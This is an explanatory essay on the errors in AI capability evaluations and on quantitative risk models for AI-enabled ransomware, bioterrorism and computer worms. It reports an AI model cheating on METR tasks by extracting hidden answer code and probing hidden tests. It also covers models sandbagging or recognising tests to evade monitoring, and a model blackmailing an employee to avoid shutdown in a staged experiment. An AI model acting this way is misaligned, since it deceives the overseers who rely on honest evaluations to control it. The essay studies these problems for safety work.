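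A wide interval matters less when even its upper end is far below the level of concern. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement despite the uncertainty.

The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had a more serious problem. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by this OpenAI model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

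| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting cheating as failure probably makes the model look too weak, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time human work. No interval in the table includes the uncertainty about which rule to use.

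METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The trend is reasonable evidence that a model is not far ahead of its predecessors, but it would be least useful for a model that did make a sudden jump.

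Cheating sometimes makes little difference to a score. Anthropic (2026) improved its detection of cheating after publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6 and found three more cases in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. The score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. The exam has many questions, whereas METR has only a few very long tasks, so a handful of disputed attempts can change METR's estimate a lot.

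### Software, safeguards and faulty answer keys

Changing the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test, can affect a result as much as moving to a new generation of models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract, game-like environments that measures how efficiently an AI system learns something new. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, the Provider Adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers pointed to the model's dependence on a harness that rival developers could not use.

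The right score to use depends on the purpose. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions. For a decision about danger, the higher score is usually more relevant, since a determined user may also build better software. If a threshold specifies only a benchmark and a score, such as 80%, the same model could fall above or below it depending on the harness.

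In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, says that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing a system and then several agents working together. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in the same article that he finds it very difficult to ensure that results generalise far beyond the settings in which evaluators test the model.

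Safeguards can make a capability test understate what a model can do. Claude Fable 5 answered 93.18% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which put it in second place. When testers counted its refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The lower score may fairly describe what an ordinary user gets, but it would be a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who had stolen the weights or bypassed the refusals. Evaluators therefore sometimes ask for a version without safeguards, and OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

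A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers long used to measure coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the set, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The faulty tests lowered models' scores and the exposure in training raised them, so nobody could correct a score without knowing the size of both effects. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

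### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when the strongest models solve nearly all of it. A high score then shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how much more it has. A developer can no longer use the test to show that a model is below a threshold, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests.

In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks but noted that the set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By May, METR had added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR pointed out in a review.

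Employees who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark does not reveal, but they can also share a wrong impression, which asking more of them would not correct. When METR later investigated Anthropic's research, employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

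Evaluators can write harder tasks, though these may be harder to score. When Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they said that abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. The update included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This leaves room to measure improvement, but the score depends on the researchers' opinions, whereas software could check the earlier tasks.

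### Whether the test measures the danger

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A test can be precise and repeatable but lack construct validity. For example, evaluators could measure a model's knowledge of virology to within half a percentage point and still be unsure whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen.

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic's first scaling policy, the company's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* warned that many existing tests were limited as indicators of capability or safety. On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published a post recommending ways to build safety evaluations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's admission that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

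Much of the post is about what to count. Many evaluations use the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, but it would fail a person in crisis who needed support or directions to human help. A biologist may also have a legitimate reason to ask about a pathogen. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. These rates are similar to the miss and false alarm rates above, but they describe how a model responds to requests rather than how a test classifies models.

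Single-question tests also miss failures that emerge during a conversation. A person who wants harmful information may work up to it, and a model that responds well to the first message may provide that information by the fifth. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed used isolated exchanges. Anthropic also warned that apparently small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how evaluators arrange the possible answers, can change results. It asked developers to report statistical uncertainty, document test settings so that others can reproduce the results, and compare AI graders with human experts.

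This is good advice, and most of it would reduce random error or improve repeatability. It would do less to reduce bias in tests of catastrophic abilities, because nobody can compare an expert's grade with a real attack. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models, so outsiders would need access to reproduce it.

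Epoch AI examined developers' biology tests and concluded that they did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Arguably, the tests left out important physical obstacles, which only a laboratory trial could address. Epoch AI still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 safeguards, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible. Tests like these, which have poor construct validity, can justify a precaution even though they are far too weak to support a claim of safety.

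Tests of persuasion have a similar problem. A speaker in FAR.AI's *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* describes tasks such as convincing someone to give to charity or to believe something false. These tasks can be trivial if the person doesn't care much and impossible if the person is an expert. Evaluators can therefore get almost any score by choosing the participants, and it is unclear which participants would resemble the targets of a real attack.

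Critics make the same kind of objection to METR's time horizon. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. Software can check the tasks' solutions, mistakes are rarely punished, and the tasks do not involve working with others. METR accepts much of this. It says that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that its human times are probably too long because the people it paid had less background knowledge than people who do such work in their own jobs.

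Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on such benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. It finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This evidence is useful because it comes from the kind of work that the benchmark is meant to represent, but it doesn't show that benchmarks overstate every danger. Breaking into a computer system, for instance, has a clear sign of success, so results on checkable tasks may carry over to it better than to open-ended research.

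### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pressure gauge, which gives the same reading whether or not anyone is inspecting it, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness. The model could also "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability.

Anthropic has become more concerned that its models can tell when they are being tested. Its 2025 pilot report on sabotage cited the models' limited capability for subtle reasoning about evaluation as a reason to trust the results. Its 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers two motives for sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities. A model might underperform to improve its chances of release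 or reduce monitoring, or because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly. The company is trying to make its tests more realistic, but acknowledges that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect.

The earlier calculation used a sensitivity of 90% for all dangerous models. If some of those models sandbag, by recognising the test and hiding their ability, the test may miss almost all of them while still detecting nearly all the others. An average sensitivity would then be misleading, because the models that are best at deception are likely to be among the most dangerous.

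Evaluation awareness also weakens alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with much of the company's argument but questioned how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and thought similar ones might have gone undetected.

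Misses can have simpler causes too. *Section 4a*, part of a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, describes the testing done before Anthropic let employees use the model in tools that allow it to act on its own. A team spent 24 hours on about a dozen parallel assessments and found no coherent misaligned goals, but the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, when employees were using the model under monitoring. This is one of the few cases in which a later observation exposed a miss. It suggests that developers could start to estimate miss rates by comparing test results with monitored use, at least for behaviour common enough to turn up there.

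Staged tests can also produce false alarms. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models had access to the emails of a fictional employee who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until it happened. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute that criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Without a control, an evaluator cannot tell how much of the behaviour comes from the model and how much from the pressure of the scenario. The researchers responded that extreme scenarios reveal what a model is capable of, which is a fair defence as long as the result is not treated as a forecast of ordinary behaviour.

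Good results are harder to interpret when models may be hiding bad behaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, similarly wrote that they were unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

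### What test error does to a decision

A threshold reduces a measurement to a yes or a no, so an error in the measurement can produce the wrong answer. Suppose a developer promised stronger safeguards for models with a time horizon above 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would fall below the threshold, although its interval extends to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's standard rule for scoring cheating but above it under the other two rules, so the choice of rule would decide whether the model required the safeguards.

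An operator can partly allow for this by acting on the upper end of the interval instead of the central estimate. Both models would then trigger the safeguards. This reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and how worthwhile that trade-off is depends on how burdensome the safeguards are.

A probabilistic risk assessment can carry the error through to the result. In the invented example of a novice and a pathogen, a thousand attempts a year and an uplift of 0.2 percentage points added two successful attacks a year. If an uplift study could only place the uplift between 0.05 and 0.8 percentage points, the risk model would give a range of 0.5 to 8 extra successful attacks a year. The decision-maker can see how uncertain the estimate is and choose how cautious to be.

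This works only if analysts know how large the error is. They can include the scatter between test runs fairly easily. They have to guess the error from weak elicitation, sandbagging or a test that measures the wrong ability, and if they leave these errors out, the range will be too narrow. In METR's work on Anthropic's research, for example, the interval for the benchmark index was 1.5 to 2.8, but METR thought the true acceleration in well-defined tasks might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, Infobae reports. METR had the company's internal data and years of benchmark scores. For an ability such as making a pathogen, analysts have far fewer results and must set most of the interval's width by judgment.

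## How a probabilistic risk model of an AI system is built

A capability evaluation produces a score, and a risk model has to turn that score into an estimate of harm. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published one of the first detailed methods for doing this in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

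1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into risk factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how AI at each level of the indicator would change each factor.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The best one to follow from start to finish is a ransomware attack on a small company, because it is the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI.

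### Scenarios and risk factors

SaferAI sorts cyberattacks by who carries them out, whom they target and how they work. It ranks attackers on a five-level RAND scale, from hobbyists to the most important operations of the most capable states. This gives too many combinations to model, so the team kept attacks that were realistic, had been common in the past and were likely to benefit from AI, and dropped near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the final list, which includes an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments and a state unit stealing missile designs.

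When choosing scenarios, SaferAI left out attacks where it expected AI to make little difference, so even if AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios, that doesn't mean it makes most cyberattacks worse.

In the ransomware scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data and encrypts its systems. It demands money both for the decryption key and for keeping the data private. Such groups are usually "affiliates" that use a larger criminal operation's ransomware and give that operation about a fifth of the ransom.

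SaferAI calculates the harm as a product of four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

Separate factors let analysts distinguish an AI system that brings new people into crime from one that lets existing gangs attack more often or extract more money from each victim.

SaferAI breaks the probability of success into parts taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides what hackers do into 14 tactics. An analyst includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack and no other step already accounts for it. This simplifies real attacks, where a hacker can partly succeed at a step and carry on.

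### The baseline without AI

Ransomware groups don't publish their membership, so SaferAI estimated the number of attackers from partial information. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates at its peak. SaferAI assumed that the three largest operations have 150 affiliates each and that five others have 50 each, for a total of 700. It assumed that about 200 of these are groups of roughly ten people, and that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80. If 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, 32 remain, and if 29% of the 32 break in through a software flaw, there are about ten. More extreme assumptions gave a low estimate of one group and a high estimate of 40.

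The researchers estimated the number of attempts per year in two ways. A group of ten could staff about 150, while historical data on successful attacks suggested about 350. They chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

The attack then has to get through nine steps that can fail. SaferAI's best guesses for the five that matter most are:

| Step | What the attacker does | Chance of success without AI |
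|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Breaks into the network | 60% |
| Execution | Runs malicious code | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gains administrator rights | 70% |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other machines | 65% |
| Impact | Encrypts the data | 80% |

These multiply to 11%. The other four steps, such as collecting the data and sending it out, each have a chance of roughly 80% to 90%, which lowers the overall chance to 6.4%.

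A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. SaferAI assumes that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment is $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. Recovery, including lost business, adds $650,000. The baseline is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

Anyone who disagrees with the total can find the estimate they dispute and change only that. For example, a critic who thinks 60% of the gangs both steal and encrypt data, rather than 40%, would raise the total by half.

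The researchers also checked whether the result was plausible. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is believable. If every affiliate in the world earned at the same rate, ransoms would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million for 2024. The two totals are fairly close, but this comparison covers only ransoms, and recovery costs make up four-fifths of the harm in the model.

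### Benchmarks as indicators

SaferAI next needed a way to describe how capable the attackers' AI system is. It looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model grade the answers. It kept Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

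Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks. SaferAI used BountyBench for breaking in, running code, gaining administrator rights, and the number of attackers and attempts. It used Cybench for spreading through the network, encrypting the data, and the size of the ransom and recovery costs. Some of these matches are poor. For example, SaferAI used Cybench for ransom negotiation because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography, and stronger encryption may put more pressure on the victim. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

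To keep the experts' questions manageable, SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest task it can complete. The experts had to assume that it could also complete every easier task, but real systems don't always follow this order. The best BountyBench result its researchers knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent that found the flaw in five of the 47 tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would bring the total above 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to do those 14 tasks and nothing harder. The agent had completed only two of them, plus three much harder tasks.

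This conversion is crude, and the scores behind it are out of date, since SaferAI's "state of the art" means the best systems of late 2025. OpenAI has since placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability, and Astra could give attackers much more help than SaferAI assumed in its risk model.

### Nine experts, two rounds

No data connects a benchmark score to the success of real ransomware gangs. SaferAI therefore relied on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. SaferAI typically asked them to estimate the chance that such a gang would succeed at a given step if the gang had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

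The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest values they found plausible, their confidence that the truth lay in that range, and their reasons. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty each. After the first round, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) led an online discussion of the experts' disagreements, and then each expert answered again alone. To save effort, SaferAI did not ask about steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. It estimates that a single scenario costs about $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

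In discussion, the experts identified obstacles that a hacking benchmark could not measure. Some argued that AI would create few new gangs, because joining a ransomware operation depends more on reputation and money than on technical skill. LockBit, for instance, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could operate without an affiliation by using old ransomware that anyone can download. The experts mostly agreed that AI able to do only the easier tasks would hardly help attackers break in, while AI able to do the harder ones could bring the chance of success close to 100%. Some of the greatest disagreement was about ransom negotiation, since it was unclear whether a system good at hacking would also be good at persuading a company to pay.

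The answers varied more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while the number of gangs has no obvious upper limit. The spread in the quantity answers also grew as the tasks got harder.

Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, so some experts' ranges probably reflected their real uncertainty much better than others' did.

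### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo sampling

The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity is a node and an arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. In the ransomware network, the benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the factors they influence. When an analyst sets the scores, every factor below takes the values the experts gave for that capability level.

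The network also handles the order of the steps. A gang cannot spread through a network that it has not entered, so the experts estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the steps and *B* is the benchmark score, the chance of the whole attack is

P(success) = P(*s*₁ | *B*) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁, *B*),

where the vertical bar means "given". When an attacker can try two independent routes and needs only one to work, the formula is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Two routes with a 50% chance each therefore give a 75% chance of getting through.

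The arrows also make omissions easier to find. No arrow runs from the size of the ransom to the number of attackers, so the risk model leaves out the possibility that profitable attacks attract more gangs. SaferAI also keeps the victims' defences fixed and assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI system's abilities, either because they bypassed the safeguards of a closed model or because they use a modified version of a model whose weights anyone can download. A factor for the chance of getting that access would be easy to add, but SaferAI left it out because determined attackers could still bypass the safeguards on leading models.

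So far each factor has had one value, but an expert's answer is a range, and multiplying only the best guesses can be misleading. Suppose the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. SaferAI describes quantities like this with a PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6 = (1 + 40 + 40) / 6 = 13.5.

The mean is above 10 because the range extends further above 10 than below it. Likewise, a most likely value of 200 attempts with limits of 75 and 500 has a mean of 229. Multiplying the means gives about 3,100 attacks a year, compared with 2,000 from multiplying the most likely values.

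Monte Carlo sampling combines many such ranges. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies these values to get a yearly harm. After many thousands of runs, the results form a distribution that shows how often the harm exceeds any given amount. Each run uses only one expert's answers because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts within a run would hide this correlation.

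### Damage at three levels of capability

SaferAI compares attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best systems of late 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical system that can do every task in both benchmarks. The figures for the two levels with AI in this table come from language models that played the part of experts:

| AI available to the attackers | Calculation | Most likely damage per year | 5th to 95th percentile |
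|---|---|---|---|
| None that helps | Best guesses multiplied | $102 million | Published only as a chart |
| Best systems of late 2025 | 100,000 random draws | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| Able to do every benchmark task | 100,000 random draws | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The first two rows are not directly comparable, so their similarity does not show that the AI of late 2025 made no difference. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, and the two kinds of estimate can differ widely. With the AI of late 2025, multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives an 11% chance of success, up from 6.4% without AI, but the sampled distribution for the whole attack peaks at only 1.6%.

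In the last two rows, which are comparable, the most likely damage nearly doubles from the late-2025 systems to a system that can do everything in the benchmarks. The ranges matter more than this increase, since the top of the range for late-2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom.

The human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, in places over ten times as much. Their distribution also had a longer tail, and a minority of very high values pulled the mean above the 75th percentile. The tail got heavier as the assumed AI system became more capable, which makes sense because the experts had some evidence about existing systems but none about systems not yet built. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

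### What the parts of the model show

The risk model has a separate estimate for every step of an attack, so it can show a developer where its system helps attackers. A capability threshold for hacking only shows whether the system has crossed it. SaferAI measures how much a step holds attackers back by dividing the logarithm of its chance of success by the sum of the logarithms for all the steps. Running malicious code, which has a 50% chance of success, accounts for about a quarter of the difficulty of an attack that succeeds 6.4% of the time (ln 0.5 / ln 0.064 = 0.25).

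Using the human experts' estimates, SaferAI found that gangs without AI had more trouble gaining administrator rights than spreading to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, spreading was harder. The baseline's best guesses for the two steps, 70% and 65%, would make spreading harder even without AI, so the ranking presumably reflects the whole range of each estimate. Breaking in was the second-largest obstacle both without AI and with the AI of late 2025. With an AI system that could do every benchmark task, breaking in became relatively less important, while gaining administrator rights and spreading became relatively harder.

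A small company could use a risk model to decide which defenses to pay for. If AI makes it much easier to break in, spending money to keep intruders out may improve security less than spending it to divide the network into sections, so that an intruder who controls one machine cannot reach the rest. This advice is only as reliable as the experts' guesses, but the company could not get it from a threshold.

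SaferAI also divides the increase in risk among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. Because the model multiplies the factors, each one gets credit in proportion to the logarithm of its increase, so a factor that quadruples gets twice as much credit as one that doubles. In the human experts' estimates for the AI of late 2025, gaining administrator rights accounted for most of the increase in the chance of success, and spreading through the network accounted for little. In their estimates for the hypothetical system, more of the steps contributed.

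No single factor drove the increase in risk across all nine scenarios. In some, AI raised risk mainly by adding attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, and one reason given was that more attempts bring a greater risk of being caught. The increase in risk did not clearly follow the attackers' skill, so these estimates don't support the idea that AI mostly helps beginners or that it mostly helps experts.

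The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven scenarios and lowered it in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the average even where the best guess had barely changed. At least part of the apparent benefit therefore comes from how the estimates were made.

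The model can also be used to compare benchmarks. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with progress on BountyBench than on Cybench. SaferAI thinks this may be because BountyBench uses flaws from real software, so a good result is better evidence of what an attacker could do. It may also be because the BountyBench tasks SaferAI chose cover a wider range of difficulty. If the first explanation is right, an evaluator who wants to reduce uncertainty about ransomware would learn more from another test like BountyBench than from more competition puzzles like those in Cybench.

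### Language models as substitute experts

Expert estimates for the other eight scenarios would have taken $10,000 and eight weeks each, so SaferAI instead asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst, a researcher in AI security and a former intelligence analyst. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the answers, so the researchers used only one round. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

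The ransomware scenario served as the test because it had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs and the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per attack were each half the human ones, the total would be an eighth of the human figure, even if the probabilities were the same.

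The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than people did. This could reflect real consensus, but all five were versions of the same language model, so their estimates were hardly independent. They sometimes estimated less damage from an AI system that could do a harder task, although they were told it could do all the easier ones too. SaferAI suggests that the language model may have given more weight to the task's relevance to the attack, or may have judged the task's difficulty more accurately than SaferAI had ranked it.

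The results for eight of the nine scenarios therefore come from a substitute for people, which gave much lower totals than people did in the only direct comparison. These results may still help compare steps within an attack, where the probabilities matter most.

### GovAI's biological model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, uses a much simpler model. It starts with a hypothetical test in which AI increases the share of STEM undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The report estimates that, if a study of operational risk also found significant results, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages. The estimate draws on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency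 of comparable events.

Some arithmetic shows what these figures imply. The increase is half a percentage point, or one extra epidemic every 200 years. If that causes 10,000 extra deaths a year on average, each epidemic must kill

10,000 / 0.005 = 2 million people.

(If the 10,000 deaths correspond to the full 0.6%, the figure is about 1.7 million.) This is an average, and could come from nine outbreaks that soon die out and one that kills 20 million people. The damages of $120 billion come to $12 million per death.

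A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how many attackers there are. Suppose that the chance of an epidemic is proportional to the share of potential attackers who can make the pathogen, and that the whole increase comes from the extra 10 percentage points. Then

0.005 / 0.10 = 0.05,

so if every potential attacker could make the pathogen, there would be one epidemic every twenty years. That could mean one serious attempt a year with a 5% chance of getting through all the remaining steps, or one attempt every five years with a 25% chance. The original risk of 0.1% also implies that only 2% could make the pathogen without AI, because 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02. AI would therefore raise the share from 2% to 12%, which is the sixfold increase in the report's estimate.

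The actual assumptions may be different, because the significant results in the operational study could account for some of the increase. If 5% could already make the pathogen, ten more points would only triple the risk, and better planning or some other advantage would have to double it again. But the exercise helps people see which assumptions to dispute. A laboratory trial could reduce the uncertainty about the 10-percentage-point increase, but not about how many people want to cause an epidemic. If an average epidemic killed 200,000 people rather than 2 million, the expected toll would fall to 1,000 a year with the same AI system and attackers.

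Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges, though all their forecasts were highly uncertain. The damage estimates are even higher in scenarios where AI can also help discover new viruses.

### Worms, and methods with less detail

Ransomware gangs attack thousands of companies a year, so an analyst has some data on the baseline. Destructive computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, are rare but can do far more damage at once. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) models worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread worldwide in 2017. It identifies the main obstacle as an "elite exploit", which attacks widely used software, spreads without any user action and lets the attacker run code with high privileges.

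The model has three parts: whether attackers can build such a worm, whether they are willing to release it, and how much damage would result. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, the extra damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. GovAI also ran a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. When respondents assumed this ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

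GovAI's two models start from an ability that attackers have gained, while SaferAI starts from a benchmark score. GovAI therefore doesn't have to infer from a system's score on hacking puzzles how much it would help in a ransom negotiation. But the developer then has to find out whether its AI system gives people that ability. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that companies should test whether a system can develop elite exploits and consider protections if it can develop such exploits. The experts agreed that the danger deserves attention but disagreed about which protections would work best.

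SaferAI is not alone in using Bayesian networks. In January 2026, researchers at Berkeley proposed using them to help set thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) aim for wider coverage with less detail. As Murray and colleagues describe it in their account of the method, an assessor works systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of different fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. The assessor uses these to identify hazards and then traces how each could lead to harm. For the likelihood, the formula has three terms:

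P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The assessor picks a likelihood from broad bands that span orders of magnitude, rather than estimating a precise probability. Combining it with a severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, gives one of ten risk levels. An assessor can cover many more hazards this way than SaferAI could with 50 sets of estimates per expert for each scenario. Murray and colleagues worry that the number of scenarios could become overwhelming.

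Broad probability bands are sensible when nobody could defend a more precise figure, but they don't show improvements too small to move the estimate into another band. If a new safeguard cuts the chance of misuse from 8% to 4%, for example, the estimate stays in the 1% to 10% band even though the expected harm has halved.

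## Whether the risk estimates can carry a decision

SaferAI estimates that ransomware attackers using the AI of late 2025 cause between $9 million and $1.7 billion in damage to small companies each year. A regulator with a limit of $500 million a year could not tell from that range whether the damage exceeded it. People who want to base decisions on risk estimates know that the ranges are wide, but they reply that estimates have advantages that capability thresholds lack, and that the nuclear industry's early estimates were also poor.

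### The case for a limit on harm

Capability scores do not measure harm, which is what people care about. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe such scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. Estimating harm in deaths or dollars also puts pathogens and cyberattacks in the same units. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can then be equally strict about both, whereas separate thresholds for biology and hacking may allow very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing.

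But an estimate in the right units can still be wrong, and Koessler and colleagues themselves call estimating the risks of frontier AI extremely hard. Every release involves accepting some risk. That is a good reason to estimate the risk, but a weaker reason to rely on the estimate.

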